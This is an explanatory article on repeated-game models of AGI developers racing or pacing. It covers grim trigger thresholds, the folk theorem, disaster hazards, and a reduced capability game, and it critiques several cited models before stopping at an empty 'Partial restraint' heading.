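# Repeated-game models of cooperation among AGI developers on capability races and information sharing

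## Why rival AI developers are modelled as playing a repeated game

In a repeated game, the same players face the same strategic situation round after round and remember how earlier rounds went. Economists have long used repeated games to explain how rivals can keep to an understanding that no court would enforce. The textbook case is a cartel whose members keep prices high because each expects a price war if it cheats. A small and mostly recent literature applies this reasoning to the companies and governments developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. In these models, rival developers repeatedly choose how fast to build and how much to disclose, and they partly observe each other's choices. The modeller then works out when self-interest alone would keep them restrained and open.

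At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading developers described the difficulty of coordinating a slowdown. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He answered "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026), but added that a pause would be no use "unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards. In a separate session with Hassabis, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he wished there were five to ten years left. He said he could not simply slow down because it is very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

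In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) infer from these remarks that each firm would slow down, but only if its rivals did too. They attribute the line "I would prefer that" to Amodei, as does the news report they rely on, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, but the transcripts from the World Economic Forum and A Letter a Day both attribute it to Hassabis. In the Forum's transcript, Amodei's "they" refers to geopolitical adversaries, and he was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between their own companies. So the enforcement problem he had in mind was more between countries than between companies. The models can treat either as players, as Fudenberg and Koh say of their own.

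### One round

The game has two developers, A and B. In each round, each developer chooses either to race, developing at full speed, or to pace, advancing no faster than current safety research and institutions can handle. A developer's round payoff is what it gets from one round, given both choices. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
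| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call these four payoffs the temptation T = 5 (racing while the other paces), the reward R = 3 (both pace), the punishment P = 1 (both race) and the sucker's payoff S = 0 (pacing while the other races). These values are conventional, and Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham also use them in *Discounted Repeated Games*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S.

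If A expects B to pace, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better in both cases. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. Promising to pace doesn't change this, because each developer does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does.

It is unclear whether developers face the payoffs in this table. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game a developer does best by racing while everyone else pauses. An executive who would gladly pause once everyone else had paused is instead in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to cooperation and the obstacle is fear that the other side won't cooperate. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is low relative to the profits from scaling, a firm wants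 to keep developing whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Hassabis's answer is consistent with both games, because in each of them everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race.

Monitoring offers one way out of the dilemma without later rounds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each pause or advance during a single review period. Without monitoring, advancing is strictly dominant, as in the table. With monitoring, a public finding may expose a lone advance while the other government still has time to respond, which reduces the value of cheating. The game includes no punishment after a successful breakout, so deterrence depends entirely on monitoring, whereas in a repeated game much of it comes from the prospect of later rounds.

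### Many rounds

In the repeated game, the same two developers meet round after round with no fixed end. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now.

Suppose both follow grim trigger: pace as long as everyone has always paced, and race forever once anyone has raced. If A keeps pacing, it gets R in every round:

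R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If A races now, it gets T once. From the next round on, both race and A gets P:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Pacing is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by 1 − δ, which is positive, gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

Moving the terms in δ to the left and the rest to the right gives

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R

and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 1/2. This is the critical discount factor for grim trigger, the lowest δ at which the threat of permanent racing keeps both developers pacing. At δ = 0.6, pacing forever yields 7.5 and cheating yields 6.5. At δ = 0.4, pacing yields 5 and cheating about 5.67, so cooperation breaks down. Planning to cheat later doesn't change the result for A, because the comparison is the same in every round before anyone has raced.

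A threat deters only if the player making it would carry it out. Here each developer would, because once B races forever, A gets 1 per round by racing and 0 by pacing. *Repeated games Lecture 10* (2005) points out that grim trigger must also make a developer respond to its own defection. If the strategy responded only to the other's defection, a developer that had just cheated would be supposed to return to pacing while its rival raced in retaliation, even though it would do better to race.

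The argument also depends on nobody knowing which round is the last. In a known last round, racing can't jeopardise later cooperation, so both developers race. Both foresee this in the round before, when cooperating can't change what happens next, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare state the general result that if the one-round game has a single Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own), then any known, finite number of repetitions has only one credible outcome, playing that equilibrium every time.

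The possibility of a final round is a serious worry for repeated-game models of AGI development, since many people picture the race as having a finish line. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) called the case for a definitive endpoint speculative and said development might instead be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. They conceded that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a one-shot game, with weaker reasons to cooperate. Much of the case for repeated-game models depends on developers expecting enough further rounds after any cheating is discovered for retaliation to hurt.

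### What the folk theorem permits

Grim trigger supports one outcome, pacing in every round, but patient players can sustain many others. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that credible strategies can sustain any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, if both players are patient enough and each gets more than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize that player's payoff. With three or more players, they add a "full dimensionality" condition, which roughly means that payoffs can vary separately enough for the others to punish one player without all of them suffering alike.

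In the table above, a developer can always secure 1 by racing. The theorem therefore covers the fair arrangement, in which each developer gets 3, but also some unfair ones. For example, if A races in every other round while B always paces, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B accepts this because refusing would lead to permanent racing and a payoff of 1. If grim trigger enforces the arrangement, B complies once δ reaches about 0.84.

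Racing forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the developers are. Jackson and colleagues note that repeating an equilibrium of the one-round game is always credible in the repeated game. Showing that δ exceeds the critical value therefore proves that pacing could last if both developers expected it to, but not that they will expect it.

Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a small doubt about what the other player wants can reduce the last-round problem. In a long but finite game, this doubt can be enough to bring payoffs close to any that the theorem allows.

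### What developers see

Developers can retaliate only against behaviour they notice. The calculation above assumes perfect monitoring, in which every player sees what every other player did in all past rounds. This is the standard starting point in lecture notes such as Zahedi's *Repeated Games*. Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same record, but it gives only a noisy signal of what anyone did. Two developers might both read a rival's published test scores and be unable to tell whether the rival was racing or had a lucky research result. Under private monitoring, each player has its own evidence, such as a conversation with a former employee, and does not know what the others have seen. That complicates punishment, because B may take A's justified retaliation for an unprovoked attack.

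Modellers use different tests of stability depending on what they allow players' choices to depend on. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing after any history, including histories that would not occur if everyone followed those strategies. This formalizes the requirement that threats be credible. A perfect public equilibrium applies the same test when players condition only on public signals, so it is well suited to games in which players share a noisy record of past behaviour. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state of affairs, not on how it arose.

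Under that restriction, the only Markov perfect equilibrium of the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma is to race every time, because every round is the same and a player who ignores history has nothing to respond to. AI development differs because past choices change the conditions of later rounds. A developer that raced last month is further ahead this month, and it keeps the lead if it stops now. Quantities that carry over like this and change what later choices yield are state variables, and a repeated interaction with state variables is a stochastic game.

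Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build a game whose state consists of both firms' capabilities and a steadily rising safety threshold. Firms that base their decisions only on the current state can still respond to past racing, because it leaves a gap between their capabilities. In the restrained equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader at some point stops and waits.

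Developers' past choices can change even what kind of game they are playing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Since P exceeds R, two players who both act unsafely do better in any single round than two who both act safely, so judged on one round alone, there is no dilemma and both should want to race. But the risk of losing everything grows as unsafe choices accumulate. Over the whole game, two always-safe players expect 59 each, and two always-unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss. Mutual safety is better once the chance of loss passes 9/68, or about 13%.

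### From cooperation factors to dynamic models

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of safety as a collective action problem among AI companies. They used a one-round table with two choices and let p be the probability that one company assigns to the other's cooperating. Writing their condition with the letters used here, a company cooperates when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

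From this they identified five conditions that favour cooperation: high trust (a larger p), a large benefit from mutual cooperation, little to lose from cooperating alone, little to gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a bad outcome if both defect.

Askell and colleagues wrote that a real race would unfold over many interactions, that one-shot examples were likely to make the problem look harder than it is, and that what companies reveal about their intentions and actions affects whether others cooperate. But they did not supply a repeated-game model with discounting and signals. It is therefore only partly fair to object, as one commentator did, that the single-round game was too simple for companies that would keep meeting, and that transparency belonged on the list because players who never learn what the others did might as well be playing once.

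The gap matters because their leading factor, trust, has no effect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition for cooperating becomes 3p > 4p + 1, where p is the probability that the other developer cooperates, and no probability satisfies it. Trust can affect the choice when the game is repeated. Let δ = 0.6 and let A choose between grim trigger and always racing. If B plays grim trigger, A gets 7.5 from grim trigger and 6.5 from always racing. If B always races, A gets 1.5 from grim trigger and 2.5 from always racing. These payoffs form a stag hunt, and Askell and colleagues suggested in a footnote that the repeated dilemma might be one. A should cooperate if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. At δ = 0.9, the required probability falls to 1/17. The sucker's payoff does not appear in the critical discount factor, but it affects A's choice when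 A is unsure what B will do.

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) used the same family of one-shot dilemmas and separated two motives for defecting: greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Clifton cited the arms race as a familiar prisoner's dilemma but warned that simple payoff tables fit many conflicts badly, because real parties hold private information, negotiate over long periods and monitor one another to some extent. Clifton emphasised commitment and transparency more than repetition itself, and noted that transparency can reduce some dangers and increase others. Close monitoring makes it harder for a country to build a doomsday device in secret, but a threat is also more binding when the other side can see it.

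Formal dynamic models followed, most of them in 2025 and 2026. Earlier formal work on AI races, such as a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, mostly had developers choose only once how much safety to give up, so they could not observe and respond to each other's choices. *Racing to Ruin*, from July 2026, lets firms observe each other, but a firm that stops can never restart, so it cannot threaten to resume racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, appeared in September 2026, as Amodei and other industry leaders were calling for a slower pace. It lets firms pause and resume, so the threat of both racing later can give each firm a reason to slow down now.

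## Payoffs: what racing gains, what disaster costs and how much the future counts

The first example used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which weren't based on anything about AI. Modellers base AI developers' payoffs on up to four things: the profit a developer makes from its own capability, the profit it loses when a rival is more capable, a prize for finishing first, and exposure to a disaster that would hit everyone. Much of their disagreement about whether developers can cooperate comes from which of these they include.

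Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no prize for winning the race. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, more slowly, with its rival's. A disaster ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took some of society's losses into account. The 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman includes little besides the prize and the disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its payoffs as 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a safe win by someone else, where e is the enmity between competitors. A competitor doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but finds losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

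### One hazard, three games

Suppose two developers earn 10 each in a round when both pace. A developer that races alone takes business from its rival, so it earns 15 and the rival earns 5. If both race, neither gains an advantage, but better products bring in slightly more business, so each earns 11. There is no risk of disaster when both pace. If either races, a disaster wipes out both developers' earnings for the round with probability h, the hazard. For simplicity, h is the same whether one or both race.

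| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 5(1 − h), 15(1 − h) |
| **A races** | 15(1 − h), 5(1 − h) | 11(1 − h), 11(1 − h) |

If B paces, A does better by racing when 15(1 − h) > 10, which means h < 1/3. If B races, A compares 11(1 − h) with 5(1 − h) and races however large the hazard, since the disaster threatens it either way. Both developers prefer a joint race to a joint pause when 11(1 − h) > 10, or h < 1/11. The hazard alone therefore determines which of three games they are playing:

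| Hazard | Races alone (T) | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Paces alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.25 | 10 | 10.45 | 4.75 | Deadlock (h below 1/11) |
| 0.2 | 12 | 10 | 8.8 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma (h from 1/11 to 1/3) |
| 0.4 | 9 | 10 | 6.6 | 3 | Stag hunt (h above 1/3) |

In deadlock, both developers race and neither wants a joint pause, so they have nothing to negotiate. In the stag hunt, each will pace if it is confident that the other will. Developers who disagree about the hazard may also disagree about which game they are in. If A puts the hazard at 5% and B puts it at 40%, A races whatever B does, and B races too, though it would have paced if A had.

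A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, has a similar structure. Its author, who teaches philosophy, sets the payoff of a joint pause at 0, winning the race with a safe AI at W, losing to a safe AI at −W, and losing control of the AI at D, a large negative number. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, building alone yields (1 − q)W + qD. This is worse than a joint pause once

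q > W/(W + |D|)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The same formula gives the threshold of 1/3 in the hazard example, where a lone racer stands to gain 5 or lose 10 relative to pacing.

The essay's title overstates its result, since in the author's own model the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever q is below the threshold. The author argues that the people in charge put q above the threshold, but whether they do depends as much on how they value winning as on how likely they think doom is. A commenter objected that for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If winning is as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 50%.

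Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the policy institute RAND, find a similar switch for two countries. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. With equal effort, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Any acceleration costs both countries c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

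(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, when the inequality is reversed. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the switch comes at c = 12. Deadlock can't occur in this one-round game, because when both accelerate they have the same chances of winning as before and pay c on top. Racing has only a strategic purpose here, whereas in the hazard example it also makes better products.

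### Does a bigger disaster deter?

In both models, a bad enough disaster makes a joint pause stable. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds instead that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster (here a positive number) and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the leader gets πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower gets −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and each side prefers to lead once V exceeds I/π.

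With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200, a player tries to deploy first once V exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5. Giving the follower a share of the prize raises the lower limit, which reaches 62.5 at a share of 40%.

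Tan's algebra is correct, but it covers only the case in which the rival will deploy anyway. In the hazard table, that is the column where B races, and (1 − h) cancels there too. It doesn't cancel in the column where B paces, because A can then avoid the disaster by pacing. Tan accepts this, and says his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because they model the decision before the race begins, whereas he treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. So his result describes how hard it is to leave a race, and leaves open whether a joint pause would hold if the two sides reached one.

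The disaster term also cancels only if a second racer adds no danger. According to an author's comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if the loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing could become the only equilibrium when the risk is high. Tan considers the case where each side thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The disaster term then no longer cancels, and a larger D instead strengthens the case for deploying first. If D = 200 and a player puts the chance of safety at 0.8 for its own AI and 0.6 for its rival's, leading is worth an extra 40 to that player.

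### When disaster ends the game

So far a disaster has cost the developers one round's earnings. At h = 0.2 the payoffs are T = 12, R = 10 and P = 8.8. If the developers could start again in the next round, the formula for grim trigger would give a critical discount factor of

(12 − 10)/(12 − 8.8) = 0.625

But the disasters that worry AI developers might leave no next round. Suppose a disaster also ends all later earnings. Pacing forever is still worth 10/(1 − δ). If both race forever, each round pays 8.8 and the next one arrives with a probability of only 0.8, so the whole stream is worth 8.8/(1 − 0.8δ). A developer that cheats gets 12 now and, if there is no disaster, this stream from the next round on. Pacing is at least as good when

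10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 0.8δ × 8.8/(1 − 0.8δ)

Multiplying out gives 2.56δ² − 6.56δ + 2 ≤ 0, which holds once δ reaches about 0.35.

The critical value falls because a final disaster reduces the cheater's expected future payoff. At δ = 0.5, pacing forever is worth 20. When disasters cost one round, the mutual racing that follows cheating has a present value of 8.8, and cheating is worth 20.8 in total. When disasters are final, the value of that racing falls to 7.33, because any round of it may be the last, and then to 5.87, because the round of cheating itself carries a 20% risk of disaster. Cheating is then worth about 17.9 in total, less than pacing.

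Retaliation accounts for only part of this. Suppose B would keep pacing whatever A did. A would still prefer pacing to a single round of racing when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 0.8δ × 10/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Above that value, two developers who pace in every round and never threaten anybody are in equilibrium, because each is protecting its own future. It is even a Markov perfect equilibrium, unlike pacing in the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma. Threats are essential only between about 0.35 and 0.5. Constant racing remains an equilibrium at every δ, though, for the reason Tan gives.

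A final disaster also changes what counts as deadlock. At a hazard of 5%, both developers do better in any single round by racing together. But if δ is 0.9, racing together forever is worth about 72 and pacing together forever is worth 100. In general, joint racing beats joint pacing over the whole game only when

h < (1 − δ)/(11 − δ)

which is 1/11 if the future counts for nothing and about 1% at δ = 0.9.

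The name of the one-round game can therefore mislead, because it depends on the length of a round. A hazard of 20% a year is about 5.4% a quarter, so a modeller who shortened the round from a year to a quarter would turn the prisoner's dilemma in the table into deadlock without changing any fact about the developers.

### What the discount factor stands for

The discount factor δ depends partly on impatience, which for a company is roughly the return its investors could get elsewhere. It also depends on the chance that there will be no next round. If impatience alone would make δ 0.9 a year, but the race has a 30% chance of ending each year, then next year's payoff has only a 70% chance of mattering, and δ falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

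Evolutionary modellers of AI races often weight the future only by the chance that the race continues. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes a model in which another round follows with probability ω, so a race lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. If a race has a 30% chance of ending each year, it lasts 3.3 years on average. Experimenters also use random endings. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where each company bears its own risk of disaster, the race ends with probability 0.2 after each round from the fifth onward.

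The remaining part is the length of a round. A cheater gets the lone racer's payoff until its rivals respond, so a round is best understood as the time rivals take to respond. The yearly 0.63 corresponds to 0.89 a quarter, because 0.89 to the fourth power is about 0.63. If rivals can respond within a quarter, 0.89 is the number to compare with the critical value.

The hazard also has to be converted to a quarterly rate. When disaster is final and the hazard is 20% a year, the critical discount factor is about 0.74 a quarter, or 0.30 a year, compared with 0.35 when a response takes a year. Faster responses help only a little in this example because the prospect of disaster already provides much of the deterrence.

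How a danger affects cooperation depends on whether the developers can influence it. If racing creates the danger, a longer future makes them more careful. If the danger comes from elsewhere, such as a war or a third developer that nobody can restrain, it lowers δ for both developers however they behave and gives them less reason to protect the future. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner's related finding that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing it.

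Using δ to account for the chance that the race ends also assumes that what happens at the end doesn't depend on who cheated. This assumption fails if the race ends because somebody wins it.

### The last round

Many people expect that kind of ending. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 passage, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently, which would make any arms control agreement very unstable. Hunter Ash, whose post the essay answers, argued that a country can't retaliate by building its own AGI once its rival has succeeded. A decisive victory would create a last round, and if both sides know when it will come, cooperation unravels backwards from it.

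This objection is serious in the prisoner's dilemma range but weaker in the stag hunt, where pacing is a good response to pacing even in the last round.

Abraham and colleagues accept that the arrival of AGI ends the game, but they make its date uncertain. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. In that case both countries collect interim returns: C each if both stay at the baseline pace, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Under grim trigger, rearranging their condition gives cooperation when

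c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition reduces to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With the earlier numbers and c = 6, the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, since c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 12. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that cheats gains from its head start only if AGI arrives in that round, so its expected gain is 1.2. Cheating also leads to permanent acceleration by both sides and a loss of 6 when AGI arrives. Because the end date is uncertain, the countries have future cooperation to lose in every round, and cooperation holds as long as p is above 0.5.

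The example is sensitive to the interim returns. At p = 0.9, the countries expect nine rounds before AGI arrives. If accelerating earns each country 1 more per round than the baseline pace, whatever the other does, the extra 9 outweighs the loss of 6. Both countries then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and the game is a deadlock. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is stable for large enough p if C is greater than D, but it is hard to see why it would be when faster development also produces better products to sell. Fudenberg and Koh assume the reverse, that equal advances raise both firms' profits.

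Abraham and colleagues also hold p fixed, which they list as a limitation of the model. If acceleration brought AGI sooner, a cheater would leave its rival less time to retaliate.

Uncertainty about the end date doesn't sustain cooperation if all developers can see the end approaching. If they know that from next year the chance of another round will be too low to support restraint, they know they will race next year whatever happens now. They then have no reason for restraint this year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year.

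How much a decisive victory matters can be put in numbers. Return to the hazard example with h = 0.2, final disasters and δ = 0.9. Suppose a developer that races alone for one round and avoids disaster has a probability k of winning outright, and that its victory is worth 200 from the next round on, twice the value of pacing forever. If both race, neither wins outright. Cheating is then worth

12 + 0.72 × [200k + 31.4(1 − k)]

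where 0.72 is 0.8 × 0.9 and 31.4 is the value of racing together from then on. This exceeds 100, the value of pacing, when k is above about 54%. If victory is worth 1,000, the threshold is about 9%. So Aschenbrenner and Ash are right that a large enough prize can break the arrangement, but only if the lead a developer can build before anyone responds has a substantial chance of being decisive.

### Firms, states and the number of rivals

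Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is Tan's reasoning again, taking it as given that rivals will race.

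In the same model, however, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Fudenberg and Koh classify the model as static because each firm decides only once. The commitment therefore has to come from outside the game, for instance from a regulator. In a repeated game, the prospect of retaliation can partly replace that outside commitment.

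The effect of the number of rivals is less settled than the 2026 paper suggests. Using a different model, Polborn (2025) found that adding players makes everyone less reckless, and that only the most reckless player determines whether a given level of activity can be an equilibrium. If that is right, persuading the average developer that the hazard is high achieves little while one developer remains unconvinced.

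Other modellers question whether being first is an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view, and that the fact that companies are racing doesn't show that it is. In the hazard example, this means doubting that the lone racer's payoff is 15.

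States have different options. Root (2026) models the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the one-round game both countries sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the outcome worse, as does adding preemptive strikes or the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. In the textbook game, where today's choice doesn't change tomorrow's payoffs, repetition can help cooperation. But if a successful attack or a new weapon permanently weakens the rival, a longer future makes striking first more valuable. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

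## State variables: a model with capability, shared knowledge and audits

Gains in capability, like successful attacks in Root's game, change the payoffs in later rounds. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) treats capability as one of four state variables. Young compares rival developers to passengers fighting over a steering wheel, who may crash the car long before it reaches AGI.

### Young's model

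In each round, a developer chooses whether to cooperate or defect, how much effort to put into research and how much to share. The four state variables are capability, shared knowledge, verification status (which reflects audits) and security commitments. Each has a transition equation that gives its value in the next round. Research effort raises a developer's own capability. Sharing adds to a common stock of knowledge, which benefits developers but never speeds up anyone's capability growth.

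Young wants developers to cooperate mainly by sharing model weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and checkpoints (copies saved during training). Young expects the shared pool to become more valuable over time, so developers would lose more by defecting. Young also proposes automatic sanctions for developers that break the rules.

Young's Theorem 1 lists three conditions under which cooperation is supposed to last, but the proof uses only the third, which makes the punishment, ξ, larger than the payoff from defecting. The proof also has a sign error. It gives a punished developer +ξ instead of −ξ, so punishment would benefit a defector. If defecting pays 4, ξ is 5 and δ is 0.5, then defecting once and being punished forever after is worth 4 + 5 = 9 with the printed sign. With the corrected sign, it is worth 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than cooperating for any payoff of zero or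 more. With this correction, the third condition implies the inequality that the proof needs.

Correcting the sign makes the proof work, but the theorem then establishes very little. The first and third conditions together make cooperating more profitable than defecting, even without punishment. A developer would therefore cooperate even in a single round, regardless of how patient it was or whether anyone audited it. Young describes the goal both as making cooperation "the dominant strategy" and as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. These goals differ because cooperation in a coordination game still depends on trust.

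The equations also leave out most of what the theorem is supposed to be about. None of them includes the choice between cooperating and defecting, so switching from one to the other has no effect in the model unless the developer also changes its effort or sharing. The proof cites perfect monitoring, but Young assumes that audits catch 80% of defections, and noisy evidence needs a different proof. The equation for audit results doesn't depend on behaviour, so defectors and cooperators are equally likely to pass, and rivals can't use the result to tell them apart.

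Sharing doesn't create a conflict either, because a developer has no reason to withhold knowledge that its rivals can't use to catch up. Models in which sharing harms the developer that shares need an extra term for this. Research effort is therefore the only choice over which the developers' interests can conflict.

Young calls the framework a first sketch and lists several limitations, including the arrival of new developers and the chance that a lab trains a small model below the detection threshold. These are reasonable worries about applying the model, but separate from the problems in its equations.

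### Reducing capability to a repeated game

A smaller model, with capability as its only state variable, does contain a dilemma. In each round, developers A and B choose a research effort a between 0 and 1. Effort a costs ηa² and permanently adds ka to the developer's capability, starting in the next round. A unit of a developer's own capability earns it w per round, and a unit of its rival's capability costs it x per round. Writing C for capability, A's round payoff is

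wC_A − xC_B − ηa_A²

This doesn't look like a repeated game, because the payoffs change as capability accumulates. But each unit of effort has a fixed lifetime value. It earns A an extra wk in the next round and in every round after that, which is worth

wk(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = wkδ/(1 − δ)

today. With m = kδ/(1 − δ), A's effort is worth mwa_A to A and costs B mxa_A. We can therefore count all the later effects of effort in the round when the developer makes it. A's total payoff becomes

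(wC_A − xC_B)/(1 − δ) + the discounted sum of (mwa_A − mxa_B − ηa_A²)

where C_A and C_B now stand for the capabilities at the start of the game. Nothing either developer does can change the first term, so it doesn't affect their decisions. What remains is an ordinary repeated game with the round payoff

mwa_A − mxa_B − ηa_A²

Suppose k = 1, δ = 0.8, w = 1 and x = 0.4, so that m = 4. An effort of 0.5 is then worth 2 to A and reduces B's payoff by 0.8. These values are the same in every round, whether A is ahead or behind. The reduction only rearranges a sum, so it is exact for all strategies, including threats that depend on a long history.

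Dutta and Radner (2009) use the same method for climate change in *A strategic analysis of global warming*. They model countries whose emissions add to a common stock of greenhouse gases. The damage to each country is proportional to the stock, so an extra tonne does the same lifetime damage however much gas is already in the air. A fixed fraction of the stock disperses each period. Capability could lose its value in a similar way as methods become outdated. If half of it survived each round, m in the example would fall from 4 to about 1.33, but the game would otherwise be the same.

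The method doesn't depend on quadratic costs or an infinite future. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) uses a related method for games in which the payoffs and the transition equation are linear in the state, and solves a separate problem for each date. In a capability game with a known last round, m would differ at each date because later advances have less time to produce benefits. Each developer would still have a single best level of effort at each date whatever its rival did, so cooperation would unravel from the last round backward, as it does in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

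### Racing, restraint and defection

In the reduced game, A's best effort is the point where the benefit of a little more effort, mw, equals its extra cost, 2ηa. This gives

a = mw/2η

whatever B does. If the developers could choose a common effort, they would also count the harm to each other and choose

a = m(w − x)/2η

With w = 1 and x = 0.4, restraint means 60% of the racing effort. In units of m²/4η, the round payoffs are:

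| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.04, 0.52 |
| **A races** | 0.52, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula for grim trigger gives a critical discount factor of

(0.52 − 0.36)/(0.52 − 0.20) = 1/2

A defector gains 0.16 once and then loses 0.16 in every later round. At δ = 1/2, those losses have a present value of 0.16, equal to the gain.

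The gain and the loss are equal for any x below w. A gives up x² (in the same units, with w = 1) when it cuts its effort to the restrained level. B's equal cut gives A 2x², so A's net benefit from mutual restraint is also x².

The critical value is the same for any number of identical developers. With n developers, the others' capability lowers each developer's payoff by (n − 1)x in total, and this sum replaces x in the calculation. For example, three developers with x = 0.2 have the same payoffs as the two developers above. Adding rivals increases the loss from mutual racing, but it also increases the temptation to defect, because restraint requires a bigger cut.

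The result holds only if efforts stay strictly between 0 and 1. With four developers and x = 0.4, each unit of capability does 1.2 of harm to others, more than the 1 its owner earns, so the best common effort is zero. The critical discount factor falls to about 0.42, because the harm from racing has kept growing while effort, already at zero, can't be cut further.

The critical discount factor of 1/2 also depends on quadratic costs. If effort cost ηa³ instead, it would be about 0.52 for the two developers. So 1/2 is a useful benchmark for this model, but it isn't an estimate of how patient real developers need to be.

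### Partial restraint

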